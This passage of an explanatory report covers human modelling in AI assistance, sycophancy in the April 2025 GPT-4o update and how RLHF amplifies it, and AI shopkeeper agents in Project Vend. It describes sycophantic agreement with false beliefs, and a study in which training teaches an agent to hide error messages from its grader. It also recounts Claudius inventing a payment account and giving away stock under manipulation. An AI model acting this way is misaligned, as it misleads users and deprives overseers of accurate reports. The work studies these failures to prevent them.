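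Milli and Dragan attribute this result to variation among people. The literal model better described 89.7% of people in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those in the pedagogic condition. Some people may have ignored the request to teach, or taught only some of the time. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, and they concede that variation explains only part of the result and that people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

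### Better predictions, worse inferences

Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people did not improve its guesses. The model mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour, and it predicted the participants' moves far better than a model of either alone.

Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a model can predict people better and still lead to worse inferences. Nine people each have goal A or B and take one of three actions. Of the three people with goal A, two take action 1 and one takes action 2. Of the six with goal B, two take action 2 and four take action 3. The first model matches these frequencies exactly. The second swaps the frequencies for goal B, so that two-thirds take action 2 and one-third take action 3. The observed actions are four times as probable under the first model as under the second.

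The robot now sees action 2 and has to infer the person's goal, starting from even odds. Under the first model, which is accurate, a third of the people with each goal take action 2, so the robot learns nothing about the goal. Under the second, which is inaccurate, it assigns goal B a probability of 67%. This matches the data, because two of the three people who took action 2 had goal B. The inaccurate model helps because it offsets the robot's false assumption that the goals are equally common. Goal B is twice as common among these people, and with the right starting odds the accurate model would also give 67%. A designer who improves only the model of behaviour may therefore expose a mistake elsewhere in the robot's assumptions.

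### The case for expecting to be taught

If a person does teach and the robot understands the lesson, the two can do things that a literal pair can't. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a person and a robot who prepare a meal together. The robot doesn't know whether the person wants soup or a sandwich. In the best joint plan, the person starts with tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing for a turn if they want a sandwich. Waiting makes no progress on the meal, but the person waits because making bread or meat could suggest either recipe. Pairs that used this plan always made the right meal, while pairs of literal people and literal robots failed up to half the time.

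Malik and colleagues also simulated mismatched pairs of people and robots with four recipes. When the person taught perfectly, a robot that expected a perfect teacher and a robot that expected a perfectly rational literal person both made the right meal every time. A robot that expected a literal person who made random errors succeeded 75% of the time. When the person was literal and made random errors, the robot that expected this succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 36% for the robot that expected a perfect teacher. In these simulations, whether the person taught mattered more than whether the robot expected teaching.

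In a pilot study with 12 people, the pedagogic robot did clearly better only on the hardest task, which had five recipes, although 10 of the 12 preferred it. The experimenters had told participants which robot assumed they were teaching it. In ordinary use, people may not know this.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) make a stronger argument in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 0.2, and a person who wants A puts a block at the side. A literal person who wanted B would do the same half the time, so the robot raises the probability of A only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33. It then puts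 its own block on top, completing B. It would also have completed B if the person had started on top. The person can't get A if the robot's initial probability for it is below one-third.

A pedagogic robot treats a block at the side as a request for A and a block on top as a request for B. Signaling this way takes no extra effort, because someone who wants B can start on top just as easily. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own such signal, a pedagogic person and robot do as well together as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

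This result is compatible with Milli and Dragan's ranking. If 20% of people want A and everyone is literal, the literal robot completes the right shape for 80% and the pedagogic robot for only 60%, because half of those who want B start at the side. But people can prevent the pedagogic robot's errors by learning its code, whereas someone who wants A cannot prevent the literal robot's errors. The pedagogic robot therefore seems better suited to regular users than to strangers. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested it only in simulation, so they did not measure how readily people learn such a code.

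There may also be more than one code to learn. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) notes that two different actions, each with a matching interpretation, can both be stable solutions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute the best pair of policies by optimising the person's behaviour along with the robot's, much as self-play chooses both players' strategies. They acknowledge that this assumes somebody can program both the person and the robot, which is "clearly infeasible in reality".

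### Learning how people really behave

Later work has kept CIRL's shared goal without assuming that people teach optimally. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. The assistant couldn't see the design, which was one of more than 10^400 possibilities.

They compared several models of the human builder. Models trained to maximise reward finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people, and predicted people's actions poorly. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted well but built too slowly. A model that combined imitation with planning predicted slightly less well than the best imitation model but built at a human pace. Models of this type seemed to produce the best assistants, so the best predictor was not the most useful model, as in Milli and Dragan's example.

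Real players rated the resulting assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The resulting assistant also learned from corrections, so after a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them. Half of the recordings showed people building with a human assistant, so the model could learn any signalling those people did.

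### Expecting people to be rational

Language models also make assumptions about people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave answers closer to what people had done.

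Liu and colleagues showed models 47 choices between bundles of sweets and asked which choices best showed that someone liked one of the sweets. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's rankings. People also interpret each other's choices as more rational than they are, so a human reviewer might find the model's mistaken inferences natural.

The same expectation can make a model lose games. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) studies a contest in which players try to guess a fraction of the average of everyone's numbers. If the fraction is two-thirds and the average is 50, the winning number is about 33. A player who expects the others to work this out goes lower, and perfect reasoners all choose 0. Models often lost by playing "too smart" for their human opponents, according to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According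 to HSE Economists*. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that differences between human and model play persist across model generations and ways of prompting. Models also cooperate more often than people do in versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

None of these experiments tested whether a model expects to be taught. But a model that overestimates how carefully people choose can, like the pedagogic robot, infer too much from one action. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recommends that AI systems keep considering a full range of possible reward functions instead of settling on a single best guess. A robot that did so would still be uncertain about the grass after one walk. Dragan adds that this doesn't help when feedback is systematically biased, for example when people favor convincing answers over factual ones.

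## Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company traced the problem partly to a reward based on users' approval, the kind of systematically biased feedback that Dragan warned about.

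### How approval becomes a reward

A language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further in several stages, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's reward signals measure, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

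No program can calculate how helpful an answer is, so developers ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), graders compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which one a grader will choose. The reward model gives each response a number r, usually fitted so that

P(grader prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If graders choose A over B 60% of the time, r(A) exceeds r(B) by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The language model then learns to produce responses with a high r, but is penalised for moving far from its earlier behaviour. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT is a simpler signal of the same kind, with the user as grader.

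The method is attractive because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not write or define. But it assumes that graders approve of answers because the answers are good. The number r does not measure truth separately, so if graders also like being agreed with, r will be higher for answers that agree with them.

### From release to rollback

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that memory of earlier conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse. OpenAI made this assessment early, and the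 changes were released together, so it is unclear how much the thumbs data alone contributed.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. It also did well in A/B tests, which compared the ratings and usage of a small number of users who had the new model with those of other users. OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before a release, although it had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody specifically reported sycophancy.

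The model's test results were good, but a few people felt vaguely uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described that decision as wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

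OpenAI had relied on users' approval twice, first as a reward in training and then, in an A/B test, as the main reason to release the model. The test could not catch an error in the training reward, because a model that had learned to win approval would also win it in the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, treats training rewards and evaluation scores as related versions of one problem, since both can improve while the quality they are meant to measure does not.

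### Why constant agreement can win

This can happen even if nobody tampers with the rewards. For example, suppose every user states a belief, and 30% of these beliefs are wrong. Suppose also that users approve of 80% of responses that agree with them and 50% of responses that correct them.

In this example, users are right 70% of the time, and approve of 80% of answers that agree with them and 50% of answers that correct them. An honest model agrees with users when they are right and corrects them when they are wrong, so it earns approval 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% of the time. A model that always agrees earns approval 80% of the time, but is accurate only 70% of the time, compared with 100% for the honest model. Both training on approval and A/B tests that count approvals favour the model that always agrees. Collecting more ratings only makes the estimates of the two approval rates more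 precise.

A second reward for accuracy can prevent this if it has enough weight. If the total reward is w × accuracy + (1 − w) × approval, the honest model earns more than the agreeable one when w is above about 0.23. At w = 0.3, the honest model scores 0.797 and the agreeable one 0.770. At w = 0.2, they score 0.768 and 0.780. A developer could push w below 0.23 without changing the accuracy reward, by adding other rewards that reduce its share of the total. OpenAI's description of a weakened primary signal fits this pattern.

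### From a slight bias to a strong habit

The idea that human feedback causes sycophancy was already familiar in 2025. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. They also analysed existing comparison data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

A bias in the data does not show how much training will amplify it, or even in which direction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked this out for an idealised version of RLHF. The best policy under the training objective is

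π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · e^(β·r(y))

where π_base(y) is the probability of response y before this stage and β measures how hard training pushes for reward. The only comparisons that can make the reward favour agreement over correction are mixed ones, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it.

Suppose the model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training, and graders choose the agreeing response in 60% of mixed comparisons. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The model therefore agrees 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5, and 94% at β = 10. If graders had chosen the correction 60% of the time instead, the model would agree only 0.4% of the time at β = 10.

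How strongly graders prefer a response matters as well as how often. Suppose a model has ten possible corrections and is equally likely to give each. Graders prefer the agreeing response to each of nine clumsy corrections 60% of the time, but they prefer it to the tenth, which is excellent, only 2% of the time. The agreeing response wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the corrections have a slightly higher average reward, so training would make the model less sycophantic. At β = 1, its rate of agreement would fall from 20% to about 4%, because it would give the excellent correction far more often. Training has little effect on a model that already almost never agrees with the false belief, because there is little agreement to amplify.

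Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the selected answer sycophantic more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. Because correction scored higher on most questions, a developer who looked only at the average across questions could miss the large minority where selection increased sycophancy.

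They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt grades the responses, because that person may believe the mistake in it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, so if the conjecture is right, these ratings are an especially risky source of reward.

### Graders who see only part of what happened

Even graders who don't favour agreement can reward the wrong thing, because they often can't see everything the model did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied graders who see only part of the events and have to guess the rest in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Training then favours whatever looks best to the grader, and the researchers predict two distortions.

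One distortion is called deceptive inflation. Suppose an agent installs software and can run a command that hides error messages from the log, which is all the grader sees. The installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −8 because it is harder to repair. Showing errors is therefore worth 2.5 on average, and hiding them is worth 1.

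When the log contains no message, the grader can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Never trying would be worth 0. A grader who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values such a log at −1.6. To this grader, hiding errors looks worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1.6) = 4.2, so training rewards it. Showing errors would look better only if the grader put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5%.

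The opposite distortion is overjustification, in which an agent gives up real value to make its work visible. Suppose a second installation always succeeds, is worth 10, and leaves no message. The agent can add a detailed log, but this lowers the value to 9 because the user dislikes reading it. A grader who sees no message and thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent skipped the job rates the silent installation at only 8. The agent therefore learns to produce the log, even though the user would be better off without it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

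They prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong if what happens fully determines what the grader sees. Specifically, a policy that looks best to the grader but is not actually best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that is actually best but does not look best to the grader.

In the hidden-error example, the grader optimistically assumes that silence means all went well, which trains the agent to hide failures. Making the grader suspicious of silence doesn't solve the problem, because it trains the agent to show off instead. Training works better when the method accounts for what the grader could and couldn't see. In four small tests with simulated graders, this correction led to the best policy in three cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the feedback was consistent with more than one goal, and the agent still hid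 errors. The correction also requires knowing what the grader believes, which is hard to establish for real people.

A ChatGPT user who asks about an unfamiliar subject is in a similar position, because they can tell how confident and pleasant an answer is but not whether it is true.

### Which stage of training is responsible

If human approval were the main cause, sycophancy should appear mostly when developers train models on human preferences. Two studies from late 2026 tested this by measuring sycophancy in open models at several stages of training, and both found that much of it appeared before preference training.

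In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five model families. They measured the probability each model gave to every option in multiple-choice questions, which let them separate how far a user's claim moved the model from how strongly the model had favored its own answer. For example, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 and the user's suggestion 0.05 prefers the suggestion only if the odds between the two shift by more than a factor of 18. For a model with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the threshold is a factor of 2.5, so it will change its answer more often even if the user influences both models equally.

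They found two behaviours with different origins. One is deference to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already showed this deference, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Post-training mostly kept this ranking of sources. Much of the effect was not deference, though, since merely mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor recommending it.

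The other behaviour is giving up an answer when the user objects. After the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they had held least firmly. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up answers more often than its base model, including those with only supervised fine-tuning. Later preference training reduced the behaviour in the Tülu 3 family, but in the OLMo 2 family the behaviour increased at each stage.

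*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) used three tests to follow three models through training. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after the user argues against it. The second measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion when choosing between two options, so 50% is neutral. The third measures whether it validates people, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing when they ask for advice.

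| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
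| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Validates in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came from a stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

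Base models were the least likely to give up a correct answer in Yao and colleagues' study, but the most likely in Yang and colleagues' study. The difference may lie in the objections. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection, while Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, which included claims of authority, arguments and citations. The rebuttals may partly have measured deference to claims, which base models already show. Results for Llama 3.1, the base model for Tülu 3, support this explanation. It mostly kept its answers under Yao and colleagues' bare objection, but gave up about half when the user named an alternative. The results may also differ because base models often write malformed replies, which are hard to score in free text.

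Neither study fully rules out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Much of the fine-tuning data for these models came from larger models that had themselves been through preference training, so the tendency to agree could have come from there. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also identified a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy, and in all three model families, the responses that graders chose activated it more than the ones they rejected. But fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training, so it probably had more influence overall.

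The results are also compatible with OpenAI's account. They concern where small open models first become sycophantic, whereas OpenAI was explaining why one update made an already trained model more so.

### How much people reward agreement

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, and many earlier measurements of preference data did not account for this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge both the user's claim and the response in three collections of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, graders preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community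 Alignment, which drew graders from five countries.

Much of this preference was reasonable, because it was often strongest where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This comparison shows that people don't always prefer undeserved agreement, but the datasets differ in their graders, instructions and topics, so it can't show which of these matters.

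Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the claim that graders generally teach models to flatter is too broad. However, a weak preference for agreement is only partly reassuring. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF. In the example above, strong training turned a similar preference of 60% into agreement 94% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the 59% includes cases where agreement was right.

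Replacing people with an AI grader does not necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and some of these rewarded agreement. Those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. For each of 20 values, they trained one version of a small model on instructions that emphasised the value and another on instructions that emphasised its opposite. The first version agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values, by 2.95 percentage points on average. They had chosen these values as likely to cause problems. For 20 values picked at random, emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

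User ratings show a clearer penalty for disagreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with no extra instructions and with instructions to put accuracy first, be mildly sycophantic, or be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer, its final accuracy was 81.9% with the accuracy instructions, 59.6% with no extra instructions, 44.7% when told to be mildly sycophantic, and 8.7% when told to be strongly sycophantic.

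Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They gave the accurate version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version, which had no extra instructions. They also found the accurate version less respectful than the other three. The two sycophantic versions did not get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one. A developer guided by these ratings would therefore have had reason to avoid the most accurate version, but little reason to make the ordinary one more sycophantic.

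The accurate version may just have sounded colder, since the instructions changed both tone and agreement. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so people were not knowingly choosing wrong answers. In a second study, 198 people used the assistants to improve their emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

### Pleasing the user or learning from the user

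A sycophantic model seems to be trying to please a grader it expects to reward agreement. If so, it should agree less when the user can't see its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this with four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. A user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question. The experimenters told the model that only correctness counted, and that either the user would see its reply or only an independent grader would. The user's suggestion had about the same effect in both cases.

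The result is evidence against the idea that the model adjusts its answers to its audience. It doesn't rule out approval as the original cause, because a habit that formed while users or graders were rewarding agreement could persist when nobody is watching. Developers who use approval as a reward assume that graders reward what is right. The model needs no belief about graders, just as the robot from the simulator needed no belief about bridges.

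Some deference is also reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the user is right 70% of the time. If a model is 60% confident in one answer and the user independently chooses the other, the model's confidence should fall to 39% under Bayes' rule, so it should switch. If it starts at 90%, its confidence should fall only to 79%, so it should keep its answer.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that factual sycophancy is this kind of updating with too much weight on the user's word. The models they tested followed false claims from reliable-sounding sources more often than false claims from users. When the user and such a source recommended different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers switched to the source's more often than the user's. But the models still followed unsupported claims more often when they came from the user than from a neutral third party.

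Reasonable updating can't explain everything Yao and colleagues observed. When a user named an alternative in conversation, most of their post-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. A model weighing evidence would have kept the firm ones, as one released model, Qwen2.5 Instruct, largely did.

### Measuring sycophancy without rewarding stubbornness

Counting changed answers can make a stubborn model look honest, and it misses a model that shifts its tone towards the user's view without reversing its answer. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure this shift in *Pander Score*. They wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, with users who ranged from sceptical to convinced, and removed prompts that contained new evidence. Language models estimated how much confidence in the claim each prompt and response expressed. The score is the slope of the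 response's confidence against the user's, on a log-odds scale and multiplied by 100.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 28 in August 2026, the highest among current flagship models. At that score, if the user's apparent confidence rises from 50% to 90%, the confidence in the model's response rises from 50% to about 65%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about zero. Every model did worse when the user, instead of discussing a doubtful claim, gave it a task that assumed the claim was true. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19, and the highest flagship score was 70. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth clearly mattered to the user, so these scores suggest a particular risk for models that act on people's instructions, for example by running a shop.

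A model with a low sycophancy score may still fail to change its mind when it should. In tests by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 adopted a reliable source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake. Telling models not to be sycophantic lowered both rates. In two smaller models, the researchers switched off 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy. This also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities barely changed. Developers therefore have to measure both behaviours to know whether a remedy has worked.

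### Remedies

OpenAI's remedies mostly concern how it decides whether to release a model. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. These steps add evidence that doesn't come from user approval, which the April decision lacked, but they don't correct the reward.

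Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose penalizing responses that agree with a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the example where graders choose agreement 60% of the time, this penalty is 0.41, equal to the extra reward from the graders' bias, and the model would continue to agree 20% of the time. To apply the penalty, the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and identify false beliefs. A model under strong training pressure may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

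Other remedies change the training data or the prompt. Yang and colleagues recommend selecting data more carefully from the start of training, because so much sycophancy is in place before preference training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing preference data so that it includes enough cases where the user is wrong. They also found that placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. Changes to training data alone may not remove this effect. The researchers suggest leaving such profiles out when a task calls for factual correction, which is also relevant to OpenAI's concern about memory.

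Developers may have to keep using biased graders. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method meant to make that safer. Each training prompt includes a description of the grader. In deployment, developers describe a better grader than any used in training, hoping the model will behave as that grader would want.

They tested it on sycophancy with one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to call it correct or incorrect. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned s, the grader's suggestibility, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and appeared in the prompt. Accepting a wrong answer therefore earned more than rejecting it only when s was above 1. If s is spread evenly over that range, a model that can't see it earns the same average reward for accepting wrong answers as for rejecting them, so it has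 no incentive to check the sum.

In the final test, where the prompt described a grader with no suggestibility, the rate of wrongful agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the description and 47.6% for models whose descriptions didn't match their rewards. Accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% without the description. The average combines six training runs in which the model learned to use the description and three in which it stayed sycophantic.

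The task also suited the method unusually well. Harris and colleagues knew exactly how suggestible each grader was, and many of the training examples already gave honest answers a higher reward. To use the method on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, OpenAI would have had to recognise the users' bias towards agreement before training and describe it accurately.

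## AI shopkeepers that trust customers and suppliers

A chatbot that gives in to a mistaken user produces a bad answer, but a similar model running a shop loses its owner a measurable amount of money. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* report of June 2025 covers roughly the first month.

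The agent was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff called Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and to avoid bankruptcy. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices, email wholesalers and talk to customers on Slack, the company's messaging system. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, also played the wholesaler.

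### Discounts for nearly everyone

Claudius lost money. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and others then used those discounts to argue down prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee's light-hearted request had started a craze for the cubes, and Claudius quoted prices for them without looking up what they cost. Its largest loss came from buying a large batch of cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

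Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. With the discount, a $3 drink that cost the shop $2.40 would sell for $2.25, at a loss. One employee pointed out that 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees, so the discount applied to almost every sale. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Unlike UCB1, Claudius had no built-in way to learn from a bad sale, so it had to rely on its notes to retain any lesson.

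Only some of Claudius's mistakes came from trusting people too much. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It could also distrust the wrong people. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that a restocking conversation it had mentioned never happened, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service.

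Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests immediately. This explains the discounts better than a belief in honest customers does, because a customer can ask for a lower price without lying. Claudius acted as if pleasing the customer would also be good for the business. That is usually reasonable for a chatbot, since the person asking is also the person it serves. In a shop, the customer's wish for a low price conflicts with the owner's wish for a profit.

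### A manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a more successful business. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for its stock, look up prices in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

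Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial decisions. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as the 100-plus it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A refund gives up the full price and a discount only part of it, so someone who tracked only discounts would have thought the manager a success. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash.

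Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. If Claudius would grant 30 bad requests out of 100, a manager that independently misses 30% of bad requests would let 9 of them through, while one that makes exactly the same mistakes as Claudius would let through all 30.

The two agents also accepted claims without evidence. During a vote on the manager's name, a staff member told Claudius that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. It then confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. Anthropic's staff had to take back control. When another employee reported seeing people take items without paying, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

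One of Anthropic's most effective changes was to require Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering product requests. Claudius had been quoting low prices and over-optimistic delivery times. After the change, both went up and became more realistic. This kind of check works even if the agent can't tell an honest customer from a manipulative one, because it applies to every request.

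Better prompts also reduced unwise discounts, but Anthropic notes that employees had begun to tire of asking for them, which may explain some of the improvement. To test the system with new customers, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters use it. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

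Later accounts differ. In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the machine in Anthropic's office was now doing so well that he didn't think humans could do much better. In September, Slashdot relayed a visitor's description of Andon Labs' AI-run store in San Francisco as having no customers and losing money fast. A full store is harder to run than an office vending machine, and Petersson has an interest in the technology's success.

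### Suppliers that cheat

Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Simulations allow fairer comparisons. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Under its instructions, only its final bank balance counts.

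Andon Labs designed this version to be messier than its first benchmark. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or use bait-and-switch tactics. Honest suppliers still bargain hard, and even reliable ones can go out of business. Customers may write at any time to demand refunds.

Andon Labs attributed the poor performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 mostly to "having too much trust in its environment and its suppliers" (quoted in Futurism, February 2026). In one case, the model paid a supplier before it had received an order specification.

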